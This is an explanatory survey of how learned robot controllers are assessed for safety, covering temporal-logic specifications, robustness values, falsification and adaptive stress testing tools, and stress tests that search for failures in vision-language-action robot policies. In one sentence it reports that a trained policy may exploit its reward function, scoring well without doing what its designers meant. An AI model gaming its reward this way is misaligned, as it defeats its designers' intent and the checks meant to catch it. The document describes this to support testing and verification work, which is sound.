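# Safety assessment of learned robot controllers: stress testing, formal verification and standards

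## What is a learned robot controller, and what would it mean to show that it is safe?

A learned robot controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands and whose behaviour comes from training, not from rules written by an engineer. Robotics researchers usually call this network a policy. Policies steer wheeled robots, fly quadrotors and move mechanical arms. Before a policy controls a machine near people, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough, and the two main ways to do this are stress testing and formal verification. Stress testing is a deliberate search, in simulation or on hardware, for conditions under which the robot fails. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated kind of failure cannot happen, given a model of the robot. For either method, the assessor must first define the system being assessed and what counts as a failure.

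### Controller, plant and closed loop

Control engineers divide a running robot into a controller and a plant. The controller, here the network, computes the commands. The plant is what the controller acts on, including the robot's body and its surroundings, or the equations that model them. The two form a closed loop because each command changes what the controller observes next.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking policies against safety rules using only recorded runs. It writes the loop as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), where xₜ is the state at step t (positions, speeds, headings), π is the policy, and f is the plant's rule for turning the present state and command into the next state. The test robot was a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research platform. At each step, its policy receives 24 distance readings from a laser scanner covering 180 degrees, together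 with the heading and distance to a goal, and outputs one of five turning speeds. The forward speed never changes, so this policy can avoid an obstacle only by steering, not by braking.

A learned controller works in discrete steps. At each step, the network receives a sensor reading and computes a command, which the robot holds until the next reading arrives. Engineers call this sampling. The steps matter because the robot keeps moving between readings. A robot that travels at 1 m/s and takes fifty readings a second moves 2 cm between readings, and over that distance it acts on old information.

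Because of the loop, an assessor can rarely attribute a failure to a single command. A slightly late turn may be harmless in an empty room but lead to a collision three seconds later in a crowded one. Failure is a property of the whole run, which is a sequence of states over time. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give this as one reason such systems are hard to assess, because the number of possible sequences grows combinatorially.

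### How training produces the network, and why nobody can review it line by line

In reinforcement learning, the robot, usually a simulated one, learns by trial and error. A reward function scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Sakano and colleagues trained their TurtleBot3 for 500 episodes with a reward function that favoured pointing towards the goal, penalised closeness to obstacles, and gave a large bonus for success or penalty for failure at the end. Imitation learning doesn't require a reward. A person or an existing controller demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the parameters until the network's commands resemble the recorded ones.

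These procedures train the network to score well or to match a set of examples, and neither puts a safety rule into it. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list the ways this can go wrong. A policy may exploit its reward function, scoring well without doing what its designers meant, or it may fit its demonstrations too closely. Learned policies also tend to do badly in situations unlike those in training.

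Ordinary control software can have bugs, but a reviewer can read it. If the program contains the line "when the distance is below 1 m, apply the brake", the reviewer can find that line and check where the distance comes from and what happens when the sensor returns nothing. A network also runs on code, but that code is a short loop of multiplications and additions that is the same for a safe policy and an unsafe one. The policies differ in their parameters, and no single parameter means "brake".

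When the TurtleBot3 policy broke the rules set for it, the designers had no line of code to correct. Instead, they raised the penalty for closeness to obstacles, added a small penalty for jerky turning, trained for a few hundred more episodes and measured again. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box when its internals are unknown or too complex to reason about. They note that analyzing the weights can prove properties of small networks, but in 2020 they judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for this.

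### From a wish to a specification

"Do not hit people" is too vague to check against a recorded run. An assessor must first specify which quantity to measure and what values it may take. For example, the rule could require the distance between the robot's outer surface and the nearest person to stay above zero. Under that rule, a parked robot commits a violation when somebody walks into it. If that seems unfair, the assessor could instead require, for example, that the robot stand still whenever a person is within half a metre, but would then have to justify the half metre. Stating the rule mathematically does not determine which rule to use, but it makes the choice explicit.

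The requirement also concerns more than the network. Corso and colleagues use the example that a test vehicle "shall not collide with pedestrians", which involves both the vehicle and the pedestrians, and they conclude that validation has to cover the system and its environment together. The network can't be checked against this requirement on its own, because distance to a pedestrian is defined for the vehicle and not for the network.

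Signal temporal logic, or STL, is the most widely used language for such rules about moving systems. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004. Its simplest statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, as in d > 0, where d is a distance in metres. Temporal operators specify when the comparison has to hold. "Always (d > 0)" means it holds at every moment of the run. "Eventually within 5 seconds (d > 2)" means the robot is more than 2 m away at some moment in the next five seconds.

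The language is most useful when its operators are nested. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives an example from electronics: after each trigger, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. One of the TurtleBot3 rules is similar. Whenever the robot comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it must be at least 0.5 m away again within 50 timesteps. A robot that bumps into the obstacle and backs off in time satisfies this rule as written, so an assessor who also wants no contact has to add a second rule.

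Because the rule has a five-second deadline, five seconds of recording are enough to show whether the robot followed it. If the rule required only that the robot eventually clear the doorway, no finite recording could refute it, since the robot might still do so later.

### The robustness value

A recorded run either satisfies an STL formula or violates it. Assessors often also want to know by how much, which STL's robustness value measures. The value is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it. For the formula d > c, it is d − c. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020), among many other sources, sets out how to calculate the value for a longer formula from the values of its parts.

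| Formula | True when | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| d > c | d exceeds c now | d − c |
| not A | A is false | minus the value of A |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | at least one is true | the larger of the two values |
| always within [a, b], A | A is true at every moment of the interval | the smallest value of A in the interval |
| eventually within [a, b], A | A is true at some moment of the interval | the largest value of A in the interval |

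The last two rows follow from the two above them, because "always" is a repeated "and" over time and "eventually" is a repeated "or".

For the rule "distance always above zero", the robustness value is therefore the smallest distance in the run. If a robot passes a person and the recorded distances are 3.0, 1.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 m, the value is 0.4. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which describes a software library that computes these values, gives an example in which a signal must never exceed 1.1. One controller keeps the signal within the limit, and the value is +0.048, the gap at the closest approach. Another lets the signal overshoot, and the value is −0.198 because the signal exceeds the limit by as much as 0.198.

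A real robot cannot pass through a wall, so a measured distance stops at zero on contact, and zero counts as a violation of "above zero". Negative distances appear only in a model whose equations let the robot continue past the surface, where they measure how far it would have overrun. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the discrete-time version of the value takes account only of the sampled instants, so it misses any closer approach between samples. An assessor also cannot compare values between rules, since one may be in metres and another in radians per second.

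A positive value can also come from runs that never test the rule. For example, a hundred runs in a deserted hall all satisfy the rule "whenever a person comes within 1 m, the robot stands still within 5 seconds", because no person ever comes near the robot. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library supports an extension of STL that detects such cases by separating inputs from outputs.

The usual robustness value measures how far a quantity was from its threshold. The time robustness in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) measures the margin in time, which is more relevant to deadlines, as when a robot clears a doorway after six seconds instead of five. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses "robustness" for a different notion and calls the usual value the "STL satisfaction value".

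### The operating domain

A specification also needs a scope, because nobody can show that a robot will never hit anyone under all conditions, including at any speed, on ice, in the dark and with a broken wheel. This scope, called the operating domain, is the stated range of places, speeds, loads, lighting and people that the safety claim covers. A wider domain makes the claim more useful but harder to support.

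Small changes in a robot's surroundings or speed can change how it behaves. Sakano and colleagues trained their TurtleBot3 in a simulated arena of 5 by 5 m, then tested it at half the speed in a real arena of 2.5 by 2.5 m. It reached the goal but turned more often than it had in simulation. Percentages measured in the simulated arena are evidence only about that arena, so an assessor should ask for an argument that they also hold in the real one.

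### A failure, a rate or a proof

With a specification and an operating domain in hand, an assessor can come back with results of quite different kinds.

Falsification is the search for a failure, meaning a concrete run with a negative robustness value. Corso and colleagues write this as a search for a disturbance x (a pedestrian's path, a gust, a sensor error) for which the run f(x) breaks the rule. One such run is enough to refute the claim that the robot always obeys the rule, at least in the simulator where the run took place. It does not show how often the robot would fail or what other failures exist. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one.

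Manganaris and colleagues say bluntly that a search that finds no failures guarantees nothing. Corso and colleagues are more generous, saying that confidence grows with further sampling and that a system may be deemed safe when no failure has turned up "after adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances. The two positions are compatible, but the second depends on what counts as "adequate", and finding no failures does not settle that.

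Another kind of result is a failure rate, an estimate of the probability that a run breaks the rule. It is useful when failures are possible but rare, and estimating it can also uncover individual failures, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) emphasises. To calculate it, somebody has to specify how likely each disturbance is, using data or expert judgement. If pedestrians step out more often in the real building than in the model, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many runs it is based on.

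A rate also doesn't measure how severe the violations are. After Sakano and colleagues retrained their policy, the share of runs that satisfied the rule about lingering near obstacles rose from 45% to 67%, but the worst violation was about as severe as before, with a robustness value of −0.22 compared with −0.23. Under the standard definition of robustness, −0.22 means that in at least one run the robot stayed within 0.28 m of an obstacle for a stretch of up to 50 timesteps.

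The remaining kind is a proof. Manganaris and colleagues describe the task as showing that, from every starting state in some set, the network in its environment produces only runs that satisfy the specification. No amount of sampling can show this for every state when the starting states form a continuum. A proof requires a mathematical model and holds only for that model. It does not cover a starting state outside the set, a floor more slippery than the equations assume, or a harm that the specification omits. If a robot with a valid proof hits somebody anyway, the proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions was false. A tool can also run out of time or precision, leaving the assessor with neither a proof nor a demonstrated failure.

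### A braking robot

A small example contains all of these parts. A mobile robot drives straight at a fixed obstacle. Its state consists of its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. In the plant, d shrinks at the rate v, and v stays constant until the robot brakes. Full braking slows the robot at 2 m/s² until it stops. In the basic version, the distance sensor is exact and the brake acts immediately.

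The controller is a network that reads the distance every 0.1 s. While the reading is above 1 m, it lets the robot keep driving. Once a reading is 1 m or less, it commands full braking and never releases the brake. Each command stays in force until the next reading.

The specification is "always (d > 0)", so the robustness value of a run is the smallest value of the distance d during that run. The operating domain is the set of starting distances and approach speeds for which we want to claim that the robot stops in time, on floors where the brake decelerates the robot at 2 m/s².

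## How does stress testing search for failures?

With an exact sensor, the braking robot stops safely from 1.5 m/s. If it starts 1.00 m from the obstacle, the first reading is 1.00 m, the network brakes at once, and the robot stops after v²/(2 × 2) = 0.5625 m, with 0.44 m to spare. Real sensor readings contain errors, however, and a tester has to try some of them to find out whether they can cause a collision. There are infinitely many combinations of errors and nearly all are harmless, so stress testing uses a limited number of runs to search for the harmful ones.

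### The search loop

The tester starts by deciding what may vary. For the braking robot, this is the error in each reading. For an arm that shares its workspace with people, it is mostly what the people do, and the possibilities multiply quickly. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes a worker who carries parts from a storage station to a robot while a driverless cart comes and goes. Each of the six steps in a work cycle can be any of four actions (walk across, pick up, wait or put down), which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. The worker can also walk at five speeds, and the part can end up at 25 positions on the table (five values for each of two coordinates), which raises the total to 512,000 behaviours.

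Huck and colleagues reduce this number before simulating anything. They discard impossible sequences, such as putting down a part that the worker has not picked up. If too many remain, they prioritise those that differ from the intended routine by the fewest basic mistakes (a step omitted, added, replaced or swapped with its neighbour). They reason that highly erratic behaviour is unlikely, but this means they may never simulate a hazard that requires four mistakes.

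Next, a simulator runs the closed loop under the chosen conditions and a monitor computes the robustness value of the run. An optimiser uses the values so far to propose new conditions that should give a lower value. These steps repeat until the value turns negative, which is a falsification, or the budget runs out.

The search can be guided by a score other than the plain robustness value. Huck and colleagues use a risk score that is zero while the robot moves slower than a threshold, typically 250 mm/s. Above the threshold, the score is e⁻ᵈ when the robot is at distance d from the worker, and 1 plus the ratio of the collision force to the permitted force when they make contact. If the score depended on distance alone, the search could spend its time on cases where a worker leans against a stationary arm.

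The plain robustness value has another weakness when a rule combines several quantities. Suppose a vehicle's speed must stay below 120 and its engine speed below 4,750 rpm. If a run stays 5 below the first limit and 300 below the second, the robustness value is the smaller margin, 5. A change that brings the engine to within 10 rpm of its limit leaves the value at 5, so the optimiser detects no progress. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) call this the scale problem in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* and describe ForeSee, a tool that avoids it by working on one part of the formula at a time.

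A tester can also score runs without searching for bad ones, as ROVER does. Sakano and colleagues applied this method to their TurtleBot3 and to a policy that drives in a Mario Kart game. They recorded 100 of the game policy's runs on one track. For each rule, ROVER reports the sum of the robustness values, the lowest value, and the average of the negative values. If the lowest value is far below that average, a regulator should ask for a closer look at rare, severe failures. Over six rules in the two settings, retraining on this feedback raised the share of compliant runs by an average of 43.8%. The sum improved for all six rules, but the other two measures improved for only three.

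The average violation can get worse while the policy gets better. For example, if retraining removes three violations of −0.1 and leaves one of −0.5, the average falls from −0.2 to −0.5. Sakano and colleagues state that ROVER does not address coverage or rare events, so its scores describe only the situations someone chose to record.

### The braking robot with a noisy sensor

Now suppose that each range reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The robot moves 0.15 m between readings, and it keeps driving as long as every reading exceeds 1 m.

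| True distance at the reading | Error that keeps the robot driving | Probability of such an error | Robustness value if braking starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | above 0 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 m | above 0.15 m | 0.067 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 m | above 0.30 m | 0.00135 | 0.14 |
| 0.55 m | | | −0.01 |

The robot needs 0.5625 m to stop, so braking at 0.70 m is just early enough and braking at 0.55 m is too late. It hits the obstacle if the readings at 1.00, 0.85 and 0.70 m all exceed 1 m. The probability of this is about 0.5 × 0.067 × 0.00135, or 4.5 in 100,000. Most of these collisions are gentle, since a robot that starts braking at 0.55 m hits the obstacle at only 0.22 m/s.

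Random sampling from this error model produces one collision in about 22,000 runs. Finding collisions this way is slow, but with enough runs a tester can estimate the failure rate from the share of runs that end in a collision. If the tester instead draws each error uniformly between −0.4 and +0.4 m, about one run in 51 ends in a collision, but that share no longer shows how often the real robot would crash.

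A search that uses the robustness value needs fewer runs still. An error that delays braking by one reading lowers the value from 0.44 to 0.29. If the search keeps that error and varies only the next one, then the one after, it reaches a collision in about 13 runs on average. This works because the value falls step by step before the collision. A score that recorded only "hit" or "no hit" would stay the same until the collision, so the search would have to choose errors at random.

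The figure of 4.5 in 100,000 depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If a shiny surface gave all the readings in a run the same error, any error above 0.30 m would cause a collision, and the probability of a collision would be 0.00135, thirty times higher. A search that varies each error separately would still find the collision, but a tester who then calculated its probability assuming independent errors would dismiss it as too unlikely to matter.

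### Choosing the next case

Optimisers differ in how they propose new cases, and this affects which failures they tend to find.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators with few parameters to vary. It fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to predict the robustness value of an untried case and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then simulates a case that looks dangerous or poorly explored. ARIsTEO, one of the tools that Khandait and colleagues compare, uses a related idea for simulations that take hours. It fits a fast approximation of the system, searches the approximation for failures, and checks any it finds on the original system. If the original doesn't fail, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation.

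Evolutionary search keeps a set of cases, alters and recombines those with the lowest scores, and repeats. It can handle scores that jump or stay flat, as the braking robot's does, but usually needs more runs. Like most optimisers, it tends to converge on one failure, leaving engineers with a single example to repair.

Quality-diversity search looks for many different failures. The tester picks a few features of a run and divides their possible values into a grid. The search keeps the worst case found in each cell, so a mild failure survives if nothing worse falls in the same cell, and it makes new cases by altering the stored ones. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used MAP-Elites, an algorithm of this kind, to test robots that infer what a human operator is reaching for and help with the movement.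 MAP-Elites covered the space of scenarios better than random sampling or ordinary optimisation did, and some of the failures it found surprised the researchers.

The choice of features determines how the collected scenarios differ from one another. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) uses the highest probability that the robot assigns to a wrong goal as one feature. The resulting collection includes failures in which the robot inferred the person's goal incorrectly and failures in which it inferred the goal correctly. Better goal inference would not prevent the second kind, and a search for the single worst case might never have distinguished the two.

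Coverage-guided fuzzing, a method from software testing, makes small random changes to inputs and keeps any changed input that reaches something new, usually a branch of code that no earlier input executed. It can find odd behaviour that no one thought to write a rule about. Code branches are a poor measure of novelty for a learned controller, because an ordinary feed-forward network performs the same multiplications on every input. The fuzzer needs another measure, such as one based on the physical signals. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) object that fuzzers of physical systems may keep returning to inputs that the control software cannot produce or states that the physics cannot reach.

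To address this, they calculate bounds on the robustness value for whole groups of behaviours, discard the groups that are certainly safe, and search the rest. On a water tank and a car engine, this cut the time to find a failure by up to 98.27%. Both systems had conventional control programs, whose branches define the groups, so the gain may not carry over to a neural-network controller.

### Adaptive stress testing

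Searching only for low robustness values often turns up failures that don't reveal a flaw in the controller. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. That collision is very unlikely, and no controller could avoid it. They therefore search for the most likely failure, given a model of how probable each disturbance is.

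In adaptive stress testing, a second learning algorithm acts as an adversary to the system under test. At each step it picks a disturbance x, such as a gust or a pedestrian's next move, and the simulator advances from its present state s. The adversary's reward has three parts:

- log p(x | s) at each step before the end, where p is the probability density of the disturbance in that state;
- a constant R_E, zero or larger, if the run ends in a failure;
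- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run has the highest total. The miss distance lets the adversary learn before it has caused any failures.

In the braking robot example, the size of R_E determines whether the adversary learns to cause a collision. Each error e adds −½(e/0.1)² to the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for runs with the same number of readings. If the adversary leaves every reading exact, it loses only 0.44, for the miss distance. The most likely collision requires errors just above 0, 0.15 and 0.30 m, which reduce the reward by about 5.6. The adversary's best strategy is therefore to add no errors unless R_E exceeds about 5.2. With a larger R_E, it learns to cause the collision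 with the smallest errors that suffice. Errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m also cause a collision, but their joint density is about 7,000 times lower.

Once the adversary can cause a failure, the reward depends only on how likely that failure is, so an equally likely touch and crash receive the same reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward so that it also depends on severity.

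Lee and colleagues trained their adversary with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. At each branch, the algorithm either tries a new disturbance or repeats an old one, preferring old ones that have earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new part of the tree, it completes the run with random disturbances, then uses the total reward to update its estimates for every choice along the way.

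The method needs very little access to the simulator. The algorithm sets disturbances indirectly, through the seed of the simulator's random-number generator, and returns to an earlier state by replaying the same seeds. The simulator only has to report the likelihood of each step, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The search can also use other learning algorithms. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found more probable failures.

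### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program whose internal workings were hidden. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, and a statistical model built from radar records gave the likelihoods of those actions. In the simulation, sensors were exact and pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay, which was five seconds for the first instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

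With two aircraft and 2,000 search iterations per encounter, the tree search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found them in 25 of 100. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

These percentages are not failure rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a conflict and the adversary then searched for failures. Lee and colleagues judged many of the resulting scenarios extremely rare in practice. In one of the more useful scenarios, all three aircraft received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation, because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, so it is a good check on the method, which found a real design flaw without being told where to look.

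A variant of the method compares two systems by running both in parallel and rewarding the adversary when one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. In 28 of these 27,000 runs, ACAS X had a near-collision that the older system, TCAS, avoided. With the roles reversed, the number was 39. Engineers could use the same comparison on a policy before and after retraining, when they mainly want to know what has become worse.

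### A simulated worker in a robot cell

*Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems*, a 2020 conference paper reprinted by In Compliance Magazine, applies the same tree search to an industrial robot arm. Safety fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain protect the workplace, and the robot must stand still before anyone can touch it. The adversary is a simulated human who walks, turns and leans. Each run has eight moves, each chosen from 30 combinations of movements, which gives about 650 billion possible sequences. The reward leaves out the likelihood term because the researchers wanted to find hazards regardless of their probability.

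The researchers built three versions of the cell, each with a deliberate flaw, and ran each search ten times with at most 200 simulated sequences per attempt. Of the two variants of tree search, one always starts from the beginning, while the other periodically commits to its most promising move and continues from there.

| Planted flaw | Random search | Tree search from the start | Tree search with commitment |
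|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner covers too narrow a zone | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Robot's elbow sticks out into the maintenance bay | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Part of the fence is missing | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021), a follow-up, covered six workplaces and counted a contact as unsafe only if the estimated force could exceed the limit for that body part. Random search missed the hazard in seven of sixty attempts, and tree search missed it in one of sixty. The force estimate uses the robot's speed but ignores its direction, so an arm moving away from the person can also count as dangerous. Someone therefore has to replay each result and decide whether the hazard is realistic.

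In both studies the robot repeated a fixed task, and the flaws were in the fences and sensors around it. A learned policy reacts to the person, which gives the adversary more ways to cause a failure. Both studies also assume that the robot system always responds in the same way to the same human behaviour, which may not hold for a learned policy.

### Tools and the 2026 competition

Several free toolkits implement these searches. S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox, minimises the robustness value with general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing. Ψ-TaLiRo is its Python version, and ARIsTEO extends the MATLAB toolbox. Breach, also a MATLAB toolbox, computes robustness values and uses them to search, and ForeSee builds on Breach. VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley, works with Scenic, a language that describes scenes by ranges and probabilities instead of fixed numbers (for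 example, a person somewhere near the doorway, walking towards the robot). Researchers at Stanford have released toolboxes for adaptive stress testing in Python and Julia.

The ARCH competition compares falsification tools every year on shared problems. Eight tools took part in 2026. Each had ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The teams ran the experiments on their own machines and submitted the inputs that caused the failures. Khandait then checked these inputs and did not confirm some of the failures reported by FalCAuN, which evaluates requirements only at discrete instants.

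The benchmarks include an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a line of five cars, an F-16 that must not hit the ground, and a pacemaker. Two others have neural-network controllers, one for a levitating magnet and one for a steam condenser. None involves a robot policy, and most have only one or two input signals to vary.

The table shows results for three rules about the transmission, with the inputs in a fixed format. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning adversary and stops after 100 simulations. GLLMPro prompts a language model, GPT-5, to suggest inputs and gives it the results of earlier attempts.

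| Rule | Random sampling | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 30.7 simulations on average | 10 of 10, 1 simulation |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 of 10, 18.8 | 10 of 10, 20.7 | 10 of 10, 1 |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 of 10, 47.9 | 10 of 10, 23.3 | 10 of 10, 161 |

On the first rule, random sampling found no failures in 15,000 simulations, while the language model found one in its first simulation on every attempt. This is probably because anyone who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle and no brake, which random signals almost never produce for twenty seconds. Such everyday knowledge doesn't help with the gear-shift rule, where the language model was slower than random sampling.

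Small changes to a rule can matter as much as the choice of tool. One rule requires the magnet to settle at its target position after each change, within a tolerance of about 3%. When the tools could shape the input freely, random sampling found violations of this rule in all ten attempts. With a tolerance of about 4%, random sampling found none in ten attempts, while another tool still found violations in nine.

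Khandait and colleagues declare no winner. Some tools need time-consuming tuning for each problem, and the ATheNA team studied the model's internals and then wrote a separate search objective for each requirement. An assessor testing an unfamiliar robot should expect weaker results than those reported.

### When the search finds nothing

No tool that attempted the steam condenser made it break its rule. The results don't show whether the controller is safe or its failures are too hard to find. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, and they likewise say that either none was reachable or the search missed it.

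Stress testing can also miss a failure that lies between the cases tried. For the braking robot, 1,000 random runs would miss the collision 96% of the time. A better optimiser is more likely to find the failure, but it still depends on a score that falls as the cases get closer to failure. It can also search only the disturbances that the tester allowed to vary, so a search over range errors cannot reveal that the brake fades when hot.

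Some tools attach a statistical bound to their results. Part-X, a search method within Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of the input space that leads to failure. For one rule about the line of cars, it found violations in all ten attempts but still reported an upper bound of zero on that share at 95% confidence. Such a bound does not prove that no failures exist, because failures can occupy a small or even vanishing share of the inputs.

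An assessor can measure how good the search is by planting known flaws, as the robot-cell studies did, and reporting how often the search finds them. If the search misses a planted flaw in two attempts out of ten, one attempt that finds nothing is weak evidence that the robot has no similar flaw. It is even weaker evidence that the robot has no flaws of a kind nobody thought to plant.

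## What has stress testing found in current robot policies?

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the orange" and outputs the movements of a robot, usually an arm at a table. It has far more inputs to vary than many of the systems in the previous section, which have only a few. A tester can move the objects, the camera or the lamp, reword the instruction, or put something dangerous in the robot's way.

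Stress tests find both task failures and unsafe behavior. A robot can fail at its task without harming anything, as when its gripper closes on empty air. It can also cause damage while completing the task, for example by knocking over one cup before delivering the right one. Most benchmarks count only task failures, so a high score is poor evidence that a robot is safe.

### Small changes to a standard benchmark

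Developers of VLAs usually report results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks with 50 attempts at each. Many policies succeed in more than 95% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved too slightly for a viewer to notice. A policy can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies while changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives the success rates of two of them, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, and the average drop across all ten.

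| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average drop, ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60 points |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 40 points |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 30 points |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 25 points |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 23 points |

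The camera changes affect only the external camera. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera, and a version without it fell to 16.8% under the same changes.

Further tests suggest that rewording has a fairly small effect because policies often ignore the instruction, rather than because they understand language well. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, policies tended to carry out the original task, and success fell almost to zero. Zhou and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they gave policies meaningless strings of letters. They also removed the bottle that the robot was supposed to pick up, and the arm still reached for the place where the bottle normally stood. An instruction such as "leave the knife alone" offers no protection if the policy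 ignores it.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. When they moved the target object by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 still succeeded in some attempts up to about 0.4 units.

More recent policies do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 96.75% of attempts on the ordinary benchmark and 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, without extra training on the variants. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its movements relative to what the camera currently sees. It scores above 80% on five of the seven kinds of change, but only 69.7% when the camera moves and 66.0% when the arm starts in a different pose. The best policies therefore no longer fail almost completely, as policies did in the 2025 tests, but changes to the camera and the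 arm's starting pose are still their weak points.

### Searches aimed at one policy

A perturbed benchmark presents the same changes to every policy, whereas a search can find where a particular policy is weak. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on a simulated task in which an arm has to grasp one of seven objects and lift it. Much like Bayesian optimisation, the method uses the outcomes so far to pick a new scene that differs from earlier ones and in which it predicts the policy will fail. The researchers repeated each 200-test run ten times.

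GR00T-N1.6 failed in 35.6% of tests with random scenes and 65.3% with scenes chosen by the best version of the search. The failure rate rose from 36.7% to 60.0% for EO-1 and from 54.0% to 73.7% for π0. OpenVLA already failed in 95.3% of random tests, so the search could raise its rate only slightly. Choosing scenes only for their variety hardly raised the failure rate for any policy, so nearly all of the increase came from predicting failures.

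Kanwal and colleagues describe the GR00T-N1.6 result as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. But the policy itself didn't change and, as with the aircraft searches, results from a search for failures are not failure rates.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, a method that searches for failures that differ from each other. It varies 25 numbers that set object positions, camera, light and colours. Q-DEG is a quality-diversity search like MAP-Elites, but it derives the features that define its grid from the policy's internal activity in response to its first view of the scene, instead of having a person choose them. Two scenes that look different to a person therefore compete for the same cell if they produce similar activity in the network.

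The search also has to avoid unfair tests. If the instruction is "pick up the bowl next to the plate" and a proposed scene puts them far apart, Q-DEG moves them back together. It runs the policy four times in each scene and gives no credit for a scene where all four attempts fail, because the task may be impossible there. However, this rule also discards scenes where a robot could do the task but this policy always fails.

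With 3,200 attempts per policy, Q-DEG found hundreds of scenes in which π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 sometimes failed, although all three succeed in over 96% of attempts at the original tasks. A search that only maximised the failure rate found fewer such scenes for π0.5, the most robust of the three. It found about as many as Q-DEG for the other two, but they clustered around a few arrangements.

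*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) concentrates tests on conditions where success and failure are both likely. Kim first simulated 10,000 pick-and-place attempts by a Franka arm under evenly spread conditions, then another 10,000 in the ranges where 30% to 70% of attempts had succeeded. Kim used the results to fit a formula for the friction coefficient at which the arm has an even chance of success with an object of a given mass. The formula gives about 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although Kim's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object.

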